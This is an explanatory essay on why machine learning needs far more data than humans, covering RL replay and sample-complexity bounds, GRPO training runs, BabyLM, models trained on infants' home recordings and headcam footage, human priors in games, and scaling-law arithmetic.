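If the arm pushes an apple to the left, the apple moves the same way whichever policy chose the push. A recording of the push therefore stays useful after the policy changes, and the program can store it and train on it many times. This technique, called replay, saves trials, but it can't show what happens after an action the arm has never tried. Agents such as EfficientZero V2 and Dreamer also practise inside a learned world model.

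In 2013, a simple neural network learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen (Plaat, 2026, *Learning to Play*). *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* says that Atari agents could learn from recordings of almost any age, but that this kind of replay works poorly for language models. The essay suggests that pretraining has tuned a language model's weights so finely that even a slightly wrong estimate does harm, though this is a guess. Some reuse is still possible. Wei and colleagues let their command-typing models learn from attempts by policies up to four versions old.

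### A limit for small problems

For problems small enough to list every state in a table, theorists know roughly how much experience the best possible method needs. With S states and A actions in each, the number of samples is of the order

SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

A sample here is one step, not a whole trial, and the formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. The tolerance ε is how far the learned policy's total discounted reward may fall below the best policy's from any starting state.

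Azar and Munos (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, proved that this many samples are enough to estimate the value of every action, and that no method can do so with fewer in the worst case. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal* (2019) extended the result to finding a good policy, provided ε is not too large. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, gave a version that holds for every meaningful value of ε.

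The result assumes a simulator in which the learner can try any action from any state any number of times. It also assumes that the learner is given the rewards in advance, and that they lie between 0 and 1 at each step. The guarantee holds with high probability.

Suppose the sorting arm has 1,000 possible states and ten actions in each, and γ is 0.99. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is then 100, which is roughly how many steps ahead matter and also the highest possible total reward. For a policy within 1% of that maximum, ε is 1 and the formula gives

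(1,000 × 10) / (0.01³ × 1²) = 10 billion samples

If γ is 0.9, only about ten steps ahead matter. The same 1% accuracy then takes one billion.

A real arm could need far fewer samples, because the bound treats every state as unrelated to the others, while a neural network can apply what it learns about one apple to the next. But a real arm also has to explore, because it can't jump straight to any state. And a camera can produce far too many different pictures to list in a table, so the bound can't predict how many samples a real robot will need. It is more useful for showing how the number of samples grows. For example, halving ε takes four times as many.

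In theory, it can also help to learn how the environment works. Chen and colleagues show that a learner can reach the limit by using its samples to estimate how each action changes the state, then planning with those estimates. Standard forms of Q-learning don't estimate these changes, and they need more samples in some cases.

### From games to language models

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, imitated about 18 years of human games and then played 13,300 years' worth against itself, according to a LessWrong essay that disputes Byrnes's view of the gap. A person can become competitive in well under a year. Byrnes gives a figure of 40 million games of self-play for AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself board games such as chess. Self-play does make good use of each game, because an equally strong opponent keeps the chance of winning near one half,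 where a result provides the most information.

Developers of language models now mostly use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each attempt automatically. The program might compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run the model's code against a set of tests. People still have to supply problems with checkable answers, but they don't have to mark the attempts or write out the reasoning.

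In GRPO, the attempts at one problem form a group, and training compares each attempt's reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose four of 16 attempts are right and earn a reward of one, while the others earn zero. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes every token in the right attempts more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely, whether the token belongs to a clever step or a pointless one. If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

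In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) describes using reinforcement learning to train a pretrained model on mathematics, coding and logic problems, without any human examples of reasoning. The model made 16 attempts at each of 32 problems per update, over 10,400 updates. That is about 5.3 million attempts, or roughly 26 for each of some 208,000 problems. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, solved 77.9% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, up from 15.6% before this training.

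The number of attempts varies widely across other runs. In the best GRPO run by Wei and colleagues, the model made about 820,000 attempts at 10,000 math problems, or 82 per problem. *AgenticRoboRL* (2026) describes using RL to train a model that plans a robot's actions. That model made only six attempts per starting situation, and 2,304 in total, before the researchers selected the final version.

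| Training run | Attempts in each group | Total attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-AI, mathematics, code and logic | 16 | 5.3 million |
| Wei and colleagues, mathematics | 16 | 820,000 |
| Wei and colleagues, computer commands (largest run) | 16 | 410,000 |
| *AgenticRoboRL*, robot planning | 6 | 2,304 |

Dwarkesh's figure of hundreds to thousands of attempts per task is higher than any of these, but it isn't implausible for developers with large budgets. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of 8 to 2,048 attempts, using about 120,000 hours of graphics-chip time. Small groups gave the fastest early gains, but larger ones did better as the budget grew. The best group size levelled off at about 512 on fairly easy problems and sooner on hard ones.

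Attempts at longer tasks also need a computing environment to run in. A model learning to use a computer may need a separate, isolated environment for every attempt. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) reports that a single training or evaluation job may request up to 32,000 such environments. In Wei and colleagues' command-typing experiments, generating the attempts took about 80% of GRPO's computing time.

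### Why a pretrained model has a head start

A model that already has a 90% chance of getting each press right on the 20-step lock will open it with probability 0.9^20, or about 12%. That is about once in eight attempts, instead of once in a million. If the model trains on groups of 16 attempts, about 87% of the groups will contain at least one success that training can reinforce, compared with only 1.6% at a success rate of one in a thousand.

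Pretraining provides this kind of head start. Before RL, DeepSeek's model could already write mathematics and sometimes reach the right answer, so training only had to make good reasoning more frequent. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* argues that a pretrained model may need only a small change to do a task well, which takes few bits of information. Learning a language from scratch takes far more bits than RL can supply.

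Larger groups of attempts can make up for a low success rate, up to a point. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight attempts has about an 8% chance of including a success, while a group of 512 has about a 99% chance. Cheng and colleagues found that larger groups helped mainly by finding rare solutions on hard problems, which their starting model solved at most about 6% of the time. On easier problems, larger groups mainly made the model more reliable at what it could already do.

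It is less clear how far more RL can take these models. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates from OpenAI's benchmark results that RL training has to grow 10,000-fold to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times as much computation when it answers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that the data on RL are limited, and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast.

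## What models learn from as much data as a child gets

Researchers can measure the gap in language learning directly by training a model on only as much language as a child gets and testing what it learns.

Michael Frank, a cognitive scientist at Stanford University, doubts that standard methods can learn much language from as little data as a child gets. In August 2026 he told MIT Technology Review that toddlers start producing sentences after hearing about 10 to 30 million words. *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes him on GPT-2, a language model from 2019: "If you train GPT-2 on 30 million words, you get a nonsense generator". Other methods do better on particular parts of language, such as grammar, speech sounds and the names of objects.

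### Grammar from 100 million words

BabyLM is an annual contest to train the best language model on a limited amount of text. The first edition allowed at most 100 million words, at a time when many systems trained on trillions (Wilcox, 2025). One girl whose home Princeton researchers recorded heard roughly 10 million words a year, so 100 million words is about ten years of listening for a child like her. The limit also suits universities, which can't match the spending of large companies, according to The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge*.

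Some tests check grammar with pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "the apples on the table are ripe" and "the apples on the table is ripe". The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Other tests measure how well the model understands short texts after some further training.

The winning entries in 2023 used LTG-BERT, a network that learns by filling in hidden words from the words on both sides. The 2024 winner combined this method with ordinary next-word prediction. The 2023 winners outscored models trained on trillions of words, so judging grammar doesn't seem to require that much text. Most of the extra text in a frontier model's training probably contributes to its much broader knowledge.

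The contest's early rules limited the amount of text but not how many times a model could train on it. In 2024 the organisers found that entries that used more computation generally scored higher, so some of the gain in sample efficiency came from using more computation. Since 2025 the rules have allowed at most ten passes through the text.

Many teams borrowed ideas from childhood. A popular one is to start with short sentences and simple words before moving on to harder text, much as adults teach children to read. In 2023 most of these attempts brought little or no benefit. In 2024 the organisers added a track with images as well as text, but no entry beat the organisers' own example models. The 2025 edition added a track in which a model can learn by interacting with a teacher model.

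### Sounds and words from one child's home

Text makes the task easier because it is already divided into words. A baby hears a continuous stream of sound and has to work out where each word begins and ends. Uri Hasson's laboratory at Princeton University tested whether a network could do this using only the speech around one child. *The Richness of Experience* (Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from March, reported the results. *Science* published the study in November, according to *Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев* (Кузнецова–Фантони, 2026).

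The data come from the First 1,000 Days project, which filmed and recorded 17 infants in 15 American homes. *The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project* (Raviv, Hasenfratz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the equipment ran for 12 to 14 hours a day over a median of 944 days. Each home had 4 to 14 devices, and the project collected about 1.18 million hours of raw recordings in total. Families could have recordings deleted, and the children can request deletion when they turn 18. Most earlier collections contain at most dozens of hours per household. The project's analysis found that samples this small miss much of what is distinctive about each home's vocabulary.

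The Princeton team trained separate models for eight of the children. Each model started with random weights and trained only on speech from one child's home. Software picked out and transcribed the speech near each child, which gave 1,900 to 6,600 hours per child, or roughly 6 to 27 million words.

One of the model's two main parts, the encoder, turns sound into a string of labels. It gives each 20-millisecond slice of speech one of 512 labels, so that similar sounds tend to share a label. The training program hides 80% of the input, and the encoder learns to predict the labels of the hidden slices from the rest. A second copy of the encoder, rather than a person, supplies the target labels.

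The decoder then learns to predict the next label from the ones before it. At the start of a word many sounds could come next, but after "bana" the rest of "banana" is almost certain. The researchers count a prediction as correct if the decoder's confidence stays high or rises for at least 90% of the word's duration. They count a word as learned after 15 correct predictions. Each week, they test the model on speech from the following week, which it hasn't yet trained on.

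The model trains on the family's speech in the order it was spoken, one day at a time. It gets two hours of speech a day at first, rising to eight by the age of 14 months, to imitate a baby's increasing waking hours. The decoder's weights change very little at first, which gives the encoder time to settle on a stable set of sounds.

Each day's training ends with a form of replay meant to imitate how sleep strengthens memories. The program selects earlier speech, mostly from recent days, equal in amount to that day's new speech, and trains the model on it many times. Including the first pass, the model goes through 25 to 40 rounds of training per day, depending on the child.

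The researchers first tested the method on recordings of a girl they call Coral. By about 15 months, her model could distinguish 38 of the 39 phonemes (the sounds that distinguish one English word from another). The missing one, the consonant in the middle of "measure", was too rare in the data. By 24 months, the model had learned nearly all of the 649 words on a standard checklist of early vocabulary, and thousands of words in total. The other seven models gave similar results, and all eight distinguished an average of 37.5 phonemes.

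### Less replay and less speech

Antipov (2026) reports in *ИИ прожил два года как ребёнок и не выучил ни слова* that, without replay, Coral's model had not learned a single word by the equivalent of her second birthday. It still did poorly with up to five rounds of replay a day. About 25 to 30 rounds a day were enough, and more added little.

The amount of speech also mattered. With 10% of each day's speech, a little under an hour, the model learned none of the checklist words by 24 months. With 30% it learned 80 of them, and with 70% it learned about nine-tenths as many as with all the speech. Reducing the speech had a larger effect on rarer words, and with half the speech the model's total vocabulary was only about 19% as large as with all of it.

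These results suggest that replay can substitute for a great deal of new data. Coral's model takes in 10 million words a year and, at 25 rounds a day, processes the equivalent of 250 million. Like the BabyLM entries, it needs few samples but goes over them many times. A typical run covering 30 months of childhood takes 42 hours on one graphics chip, which is still a small calculation by industry standards.

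But the experiment doesn't clearly separate the benefit of replay from the benefit of more training. Raviv and colleagues set the update rate to give the model about 100,000 weight updates by the age at which the child understood 50 words, because the encoder needs roughly that many to become stable. If they kept the same batch size (the amount of speech per update) in the run without replay, that model had received only about 4,000 updates by then. Reducing the speech to 10% would also have cut the updates to a tenth. Giving a model without replay 25 times as many updates, by using much smaller batches, would be a useful check. Raviv and colleagues did find that more frequent updates made learning faster, so at least part of the effect may come from the number of updates.

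It is also unclear how closely the replay resembles sleep. If the model hears eight hours of speech in a day and goes through it 25 times, the replay amounts to 192 hours. A child's brain would have to compress that about twentyfold to fit it into a ten-hour night. Antipov notes that the results don't prove that children's brains learn this way.

### How closely the models match the children

Raviv and colleagues compared each model's progress with monthly reports from the child's parents. On average, the models reached vocabulary milestones within 22 days of the children. Some of this agreement comes from how the comparison was set up, so it is weaker evidence that the models learn as children do than it appears.

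The researchers adjusted three settings for each child: the number of rounds a day, the number of updates per hour and when the decoder starts learning quickly. They based the last setting on the age at which the child knew about half the checklist words, so it is unsurprising that the model learned half the words at around the same age. With identical settings, according to Antipov, the models learned at almost the same pace, although the children reached the halfway point anywhere from 12 to 22 months. So in these models, differences in what the children heard explain little of the difference in how fast they learned.

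The comparison also relies on estimates. Parents' reports of which words their children understood stop at 16 months, and the researchers extended the curves from there. The training speech for three of the models covered only the equivalent of 14 to 20 months, so the researchers extended those curves too. Parents' reports can be unreliable. One child's parents said the baby understood more than 150 words at eight months, which the researchers consider exceptionally high.

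The same design learned nearly all the phonemes in every home, which is a better sign that the method works. The models also learned nouns in a similar order to the children, although the researchers didn't set this order by hand. The match was weaker where there was less speech to train on.

### Why the models had an easier task

To remove background noise and overlapping voices, the researchers trained the models on synthetic speech instead of the original recordings. A speech synthesiser read the transcripts aloud in eight adult female voices, using a copy of the mother's voice for about 30% of the speech. This preserved the words and their order but removed the family's intonation and pronunciation, along with the voices of fathers and siblings. The synthesiser had been trained on recordings of other people, so the models indirectly benefited from data that the child never heard.

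Some of the speech may not have reached the child, because about 18% of what the software selected as speech near the child was a false alarm. By 14 months, the schedule also provides eight hours of speech a day, slightly more than the daily average in any home's recordings.

A larger difference is that the models learned the sounds of words without their meanings. The parents' checklist records whether a child understands "banana", while the model is tested on whether it can predict the word's sounds, which it can do perfectly without connecting the word to a fruit. The study shows that the amount of speech a child hears is enough for a network to learn phonemes and recognise thousands of words, at least when the speech is clear, but it can't show how much more data a machine would need to understand those words.

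### Meanings from a head-mounted camera

Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University studied how a model can learn word meanings in a paper that *Science* published in 2024. They trained the model on 61 hours of footage from a camera that a child named Sam wore on and off between the ages of six months and about two years. That is about 1% of Sam's waking hours, according to Science News' *How do babies learn words?* Popular Science's *How a baby with a headcam taught AI to learn words* reports that the data included over 600,000 video frames and more than 37,500 transcribed utterances.

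One network turns a video frame into a list of numbers, and another does the same for an utterance. If a parent says "look at the ball" while a ball is in view, training makes the two lists more alike. It also makes the utterance's list less like those of frames from other moments. A single pairing is ambiguous because the frame may also show a rug, a chair and a cat. But over many pairings, the word "ball" appears with balls more often than with anything else.

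The researchers tested the model much as psychologists test babies, by giving it a word and having it choose the matching picture from four. It chose correctly about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, which had learned from 400 million captioned images, scored about 67% on the same test. The pictures came from Sam's footage, which favoured the model trained on it, but CLIP's lead is still small for such a large difference in data.

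The results varied a lot between words. Scientific American reports that the model did well on "sand" and "car" but was close to chance, or below it, on "hand" and "room". This may be because hands and rooms appear in so many frames. An object that is nearly always in view gives little clue to which word refers to it.

Scientific American interprets the study as evidence that children can pick up word meanings without inborn assumptions about language. This interpretation is reasonable for some common nouns, because the model learned them by association alone. The study provides much less evidence about verbs, or about words such as "more" and "because", which no picture can show clearly.

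As PsyPost's *AI autonomously learns language through the experience of a single child* explains, Vong's model also read transcripts instead of hearing speech, so people had already separated the words for it. It learned some of their meanings, while Hasson's models found the words but didn't learn what they meant. A child has to do both at once, and mistakes in finding the words would make it harder to learn their meanings.

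### Choosing what to learn from

These models all received their data passively. A child can shake a toy to hear what it does, or point at a dog until someone says its name. Choosing examples this way could reduce the number a learner needs, because some examples are much more informative than others.

Suppose a learner has to find how soft an apple must be to count as ripe, to within a thousandth of the softness scale. It can request a label for an apple in the middle of the scale, then for one in the middle of whichever half contains the threshold, and so on. Each label halves the remaining range, so ten are enough. With randomly chosen apples, it would need about 2,000 labels to narrow the range that far on average. This reduction depends on choosing the right apple to label each time, and real concepts rarely involve only one scale.

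Experiments have found a smaller benefit. *Scientists made robots curious like toddlers, and it helped them learn language* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that researchers at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology gave a virtual robot a form of curiosity, and it learned language twice as fast. It also took playful detours and made grammar mistakes like a toddler's. A factor of two is useful, but tiny compared with the gap in training text between people and frontier models. The robot's simulated world also offers far less to explore than a real home, so the result is a poor guide to how much curiosity helps a child.

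Researchers have also studied what children look for when they explore. Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, compared adults, children aged 8 to 12 and AI agents in Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft. They measured the variety of situations players visited, the novelty of the events they saw, and their influence over the game. People who scored higher on any of these also tended to make more progress. In children, variety and influence were more closely linked to progress than novelty was. For both people and agents, variety rose quickly and levelled off, while influence kept growing.

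These are correlations, so they don't prove that seeking variety or influence causes faster progress. A player who has made progress also has more tools, and therefore more influence. The youngest players were eight, long past the age at which children learn their first words.

### Learning from other people

Adults may also improve the data a child gets. The Nautilus article *When Kids Talk to Machines* argues that chatbots learn from language alone, while children "are built to learn from people who use language". If a parent says "spoon" while the child is looking at a spoon, the child has far fewer possible meanings to rule out than Vong's model, which received whole frames.

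Chen Yu, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Austin, collects data that can show how often this happens. *Baby Geniuses* (Oppenheimer, 2026) describes the laboratory, an apartment with nearly 30 cameras. Babies and parents wear eye trackers during ordinary activities, so Yu can compare what each is looking at. A microphone in the corner of a room, or even a camera on the child's head, gives a much rougher record of attention.

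Adults also respond to what babies do. *Goo goo ga ga is more than just baby talk* (Adkins, 2026) summarises a review which found that infants vocalise more, and make more speech-like sounds, when caregivers respond immediately. Repeating the baby's own sound back has the strongest effect. In reinforcement learning terms, the response is like the light on the 20-press lock, because it follows a single action. However, the review covers how babies come to produce speech, and doesn't measure how much less language they need to hear as a result.

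The models trained on household recordings learned phonemes, word forms and some nouns without anyone responding to them. Their results don't show how much faster they would have learned with social feedback. BabyLM's interaction track comes closer to testing this, but a model that corrects text is a very limited substitute for a parent. *Brains over Bots*, from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, presents a 2025 framework for explaining how children learn language so quickly. Caroline Rowland, who co-wrote the framework, suggests that developers may have to redesign AI "from the ground up" to match children.

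### Using several senses

A child can see, touch and taste a banana while hearing its name. Of these senses, the experiments have mainly tested sight, with mixed results. Video gave Vong's model a way to connect words to objects, which Hasson's models lacked. But images didn't help BabyLM entries beat the organisers' own models in 2024. One possible reason is that most of the contest's tests concern text, where images are of little use.

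Sight can't be essential for learning language. In DeSmith's *New Insights Into Early Childhood Language Learning*, the Harvard psychologist Elika Bergelson says blind adults' language skills are "largely indistinguishable" from those of sighted people. Touch and action may provide what sight otherwise would, but the headcam model had neither. Raviv and colleagues suggest adding video to their models, and eventually building one that can act on its surroundings and learn from the results. If they trained models on the same children's data with and without each addition, they could measure how much it reduces the amount of language a model needs.

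## How far prior knowledge and brain size explain the human advantage

An adult starting a new task has years of experience, senses that constantly supply data, instincts shaped by evolution, and a brain that probably has more connections than the largest AI models have weights. A LessWrong essay argues that these advantages, together with a few known methods that developers haven't fully used, explain most of the gap in sample efficiency. Dwarkesh and Byrnes think the way machines learn still lacks something important. Experiments can test some of these explanations directly, and arithmetic can limit how much of the gap others could explain.

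### Hiding what players already know

One way to measure how much people rely on experience is to give them a task where it doesn't help. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) designed a game in which players, given no instructions, have to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. The researchers then made versions that hid or changed familiar cues but kept the same structure and shortest route, and had 120 new people play each one.

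| What the researchers changed | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual series of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects are plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects have misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space is disguised and every platform looks different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
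| Objects are plain blocks among many decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual clues are hidden at once | 20 | 40 |

Turning the whole game on its side, or reversing the arrow keys, raised the time to about three minutes.

Dubey and colleagues conclude that general assumptions matter more than specific knowledge, such as what a key is for. The two most important assumptions were that things which stand out are worth investigating and that things which look alike behave alike. The table somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the decoy version also hides what the objects are. The plain blocks added 2.5 minutes, and the decoys added another 3.4.

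When every visual clue was hidden, people explored almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the level. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. The average time of 20 minutes probably understates the difficulty, because it includes only people who finished.

Hiding the clues made people about 11 times slower. The researchers compared people with a machine on a smaller game because the main one was too hard for the RL agents of the time. People finished the small game in about 3,000 actions, or 6,500 when unfamiliar textures replaced the pictures. An RL agent needed about 4 million for either version. The human lead fell from roughly 1,300-fold to 600-fold, so these visual clues explain only a small part of it. But the players still knew about gravity and arrow keys, and that games have goals.

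Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another small game, 30 people saw a robot and a princess, assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her. An agent that moved at random found hidden rewards and collected almost four times as much as the people did.

### Giving a program human assumptions

The opposite experiment is to give a machine the assumptions that people have. In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) built a game-playing program called EMPA. It assumes that a game contains several types of object, that some move or chase others, and that events happen when objects touch. It also assumes that the player wins or loses when no objects of a certain type remain.

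EMPA looks for the set of rules that best explains its observations. With ten types of object, there are more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible sets. Choosing one takes only about 125 bits of information, whereas a network with a million 32-bit weights has 32 million bits to set.

The program scores a set of rules, θ, with Bayes' rule:

p(θ | observations) ∝ p(observations | θ) × p(θ)

The last term is the probability of a set of rules before play begins, which is the same for every set. A set therefore gains probability only by predicting what happens. EMPA uses the most probable rules to simulate possible moves and plan ahead. To learn more, it brings together types of object that it hasn't yet seen touch.

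The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games. Every object was a plain coloured block, so players could not tell its purpose from its appearance. The researchers measured efficiency by combining the share of levels won with the number of steps taken. EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 games, and higher than people's on about two-thirds of them. DDQN, a standard deep RL agent, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22.

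People and EMPA usually touched deadly objects a handful of times before avoiding them, while DDQN typically touched them hundreds or thousands of times. A robot or a car could not safely learn that way. When the researchers replaced EMPA's planned exploration with occasional random actions, the program failed badly on games that need a long series of steps before any reward.

EMPA had the important advantage of receiving a list of objects and their positions, so it didn't have to recognise anything on a screen. The games were also written in the language EMPA uses for its rules, so a correct description of each game was nearly always among those it could consider. Tsividis and colleagues leave open whether the method would work in environments that fit its assumptions less well. Their result shows that good assumptions can be enough for human-level efficiency in small games, but people had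 to write those assumptions into the program.

### Pretrained networks and new images

Pretraining can give a network some useful assumptions without anyone writing them down. Huber and colleagues tested this with three families of imaginary objects, which they made by simulating growth and evolution. They trained people and six networks on the same 36 labelled images, shown in six rounds, and tested them on 51 new images after each round. The networks had already been trained on ImageNet, as a rough substitute for a person's lifetime of seeing.

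People got 75% of the final test right. At their best, three older networks averaged 75% and three newer ones 83%. Accuracy rose at a similar rate per training image for people and networks.

Some choices in the analysis favoured either the humans or the networks. The human average covers only seven of the 12 participants, because one started above chance and four showed no clear learning. The networks' scores come from their best round, because some networks got worse towards the end.

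During learning, people did almost exactly as well on new images as on the training images, while networks did 5 to 26 percentage points worse on new images. The networks therefore first learned details that applied only to the training set. This might matter more with fewer examples. Huber and colleagues cite Lee and DiCarlo (2023), who found that networks generalised less well than people from one or a few examples.

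The experiment supports the view that the marginal gap can be small for a pretrained network, but it covers only three categories and brief glimpses of still images.

### What the senses supply

Vision gives children far more data than words do, though less than LeCun first estimated, when he allowed ten bytes a second for each optic nerve fibre. In 2006 Koch and colleagues measured signals from guinea-pig retinas and estimated that a human retina sends about ten million bits a second. With about a million fibres, that is ten bits each, not ten bytes. The LessWrong essay also counts the second eye as adding only 20%, because both eyes see mostly the same scene. Over a four-year-old's 16,000 waking hours, the total becomes

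12 million bits per second × 57.6 million seconds ≈ 6.9 × 10¹⁴ bits

or about 86 terabytes. This is one-thirteenth of LeCun's original estimate and close to the 100 terabytes he now gives.

The essay estimates that a child has received about 300 terabytes of data by the age of 12. That is about four times as much as a collection of 40 trillion tokens, which takes up 80 terabytes at two bytes per token. The ratio rises to 15 if each token contains only four bits of information after discounting predictable text. But visual data is repetitive too. A child who watches a washing machine for a minute takes in about 90 megabytes at the estimated rate, and most of it shows the same thing.

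People blind from birth offer a test of whether this visual data explains human intelligence. Byrnes estimates that vision supplies more than 99% of the data reaching the brain. If he is right, a blind child receives less than a hundredth as much data as a sighted child, yet blind people are generally just as intelligent. Dwarkesh makes the same argument about blind and deaf people. He adds that deaf people who use sign language and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. That claim is less certain, because a child who grows up among fluent signers can see language all day.

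The strength of the argument depends on how much data the other senses supply, and estimates differ greatly. Byrnes says he hasn't checked his figure carefully, and the LessWrong essay suggests that the other senses together might supply as much as vision. In that case, a blind child would lose only about half of the data. Deafblind people are a more extreme test, but some could see and hear early in life, as Helen Keller could until she was 19 months old.

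Even so, the evidence makes it unlikely that people learn quickly because they take in so much visual data. A blind child can still handle objects, hear people talk about them and choose what to explore next. These experiences may provide a lot of useful information in few bits.

### What a genome can store

Another explanation is that evolution did the equivalent of pretraining over hundreds of millions of years. Dwarkesh objects that the genome is too small to hold the result. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each has four possible values and so takes two bits, which means the genome contains at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Dwarkesh gives 3 gigabytes, which is the size at one byte per base pair.

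By his estimate, a frontier model has about 5 trillion weights. At one byte per weight, they take up 5 terabytes, more than 6,000 times what the genome can hold. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its nerve cells, so the genome has only 0.00006 bits for each, too few to specify their individual strengths. Most of the information about those strengths has to come from experience.

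But a small amount of information can still make learning much faster. In the bound for a perfect rule at 1% error, each bit a learner already has reduces the number of labels required by about 69. A million well-chosen bits, less than 0.02% of the genome, would reduce it by up to 69 million. This is a worst-case guarantee, so the real reduction could be much smaller, but it shows why the genome can be useful without storing a trained network.

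Evolution may have given people general assumptions about the world. Dubey and colleagues note that infants have a basic notion of objects by two months and start to group things by similarity at three to five months. They become able to recognise individual objects quickly and accurately at about 18 to 24 months. This order roughly matches how much each kind of knowledge helped adults in the game. But knowledge that appears early isn't necessarily innate, because infants can learn a lot in two months.

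Evolution could also have supplied goals. Dwarkesh thinks it probably found both good settings for the brain's learning process and the quantities that process optimizes. Curiosity is a plausible example. The agent that solved Dubey and colleagues' small game had a built-in reward for reaching situations it couldn't predict. A similar agent without this reward was still far from finishing after 10 million steps.

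### How much data a larger brain could save

Larger networks usually need less data to reach the same performance, so the size of the brain might explain some of its efficiency. A 2022 DeepMind study, known as Chinchilla after one of its models, fitted this formula to the training results of language models:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that no model can avoid. A, B, α and β are constants. The second term is the extra loss from too few weights, and the third is the extra loss from too little data.

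The amount of computation is roughly proportional to N × D. For a fixed budget, 1% more weights therefore means about 1% less data. A small change of this kind reduces the size term by α% and increases the data term by β%. When the budget is divided in the best way, the two effects cancel:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The size term is then β/α times the data term, so the avoidable loss is (1 + β/α) × B/D^β.

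With unlimited weights, the size term disappears. A smaller amount of data, D′, can then produce the same loss if the data term alone equals the old total:

B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the study's exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, this is 1.82^3.57, so unlimited weights would reduce the data needed by a factor of only about 8.5. Dwarkesh rounds this to ten and concludes that larger models can't match people, whom he considers thousands to millions of times more efficient.

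The result depends on several assumptions, and the factor changes a great deal with some of them.

| Starting point and change | Reduction in data needed |
|---|---|
| Best division of the budget, 20 times as many weights | 4.5 times |
| Best division of the budget, unlimited weights | 8.5 times |
| 17.5 times the best amount of text per weight, unlimited weights | 50 times |
| Best division of the budget, unlimited weights, both exponents 0.14 | 140 times |

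The first row is closest to the brain on Dwarkesh's figures, because the brain's 100 trillion synapses are 20 times as many as a model's 5 trillion weights. Equating a synapse with a weight is only a guess. The third row describes a fairly small model trained on a great deal of text. Developers often build such models because they are cheap to run. The exponent in the last row is close to the one Cagnetta and colleagues found for Wikipedia articles.

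The formula also assumes that extra weights don't change how much a model learns from each token, and that the same trend continues far beyond the models in the study. It can't predict what a different training method would achieve. It doesn't account for repeated text either. According to the LessWrong essay, training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on an equal amount of new text.

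A more basic problem is that the formula compares models with the same loss. Language models already predict text better than people do, so a person who has taken in 200 million words hasn't reached a frontier model's loss. The calculation shows that size alone can't make today's methods vastly more efficient at predicting text, but not how much data a very large model would need to match a person at reasoning or conversation.

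### Learning to drive in 20 hours

The usual driving comparison leaves out the teenager's earlier experience and how well each learner has to drive. A driver with 20 hours of practice is still a beginner. A company needs its cars to drive much more safely than a beginner, and part of its extra data goes towards meeting that higher standard.

Network size may matter more for self-driving cars than for language models. According to the LessWrong essay, the computer in Tesla's current cars has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion weights at four bits each. The brain has about 3,000 times as many synapses. Tesla can train with much larger computers, but the network that steers the car has to fit on the car's own computer. This resembles the third row of the table, in which a small network trains on a great deal of data, though the exponents for driving may be quite different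 from those for text.

Byrnes also objects to the usual comparison and proposes a fairer test. An existing general-purpose learning algorithm would spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, then get 30 hours of driving practice. Byrnes argues that it still wouldn't drive as well as a person. If it could, he thinks someone would have built a self-driving car this way, because that would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

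The LessWrong essay agrees that a few algorithmic ideas are missing, but attributes much of the difficulty to hardware. It gives about a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, with familiar improvements, could use about two years of varied driving to learn to drive as well as a person. That system would need over 1,000 times the memory in Tesla's cars. Two years is about 17,500 hours, which is almost 900 times a teenager's driving practice but less than a fifth of their waking life. Since nobody has built such a system, the absence of a working car is weaker evidence than Byrnes suggests.

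### Learning unfamiliar games

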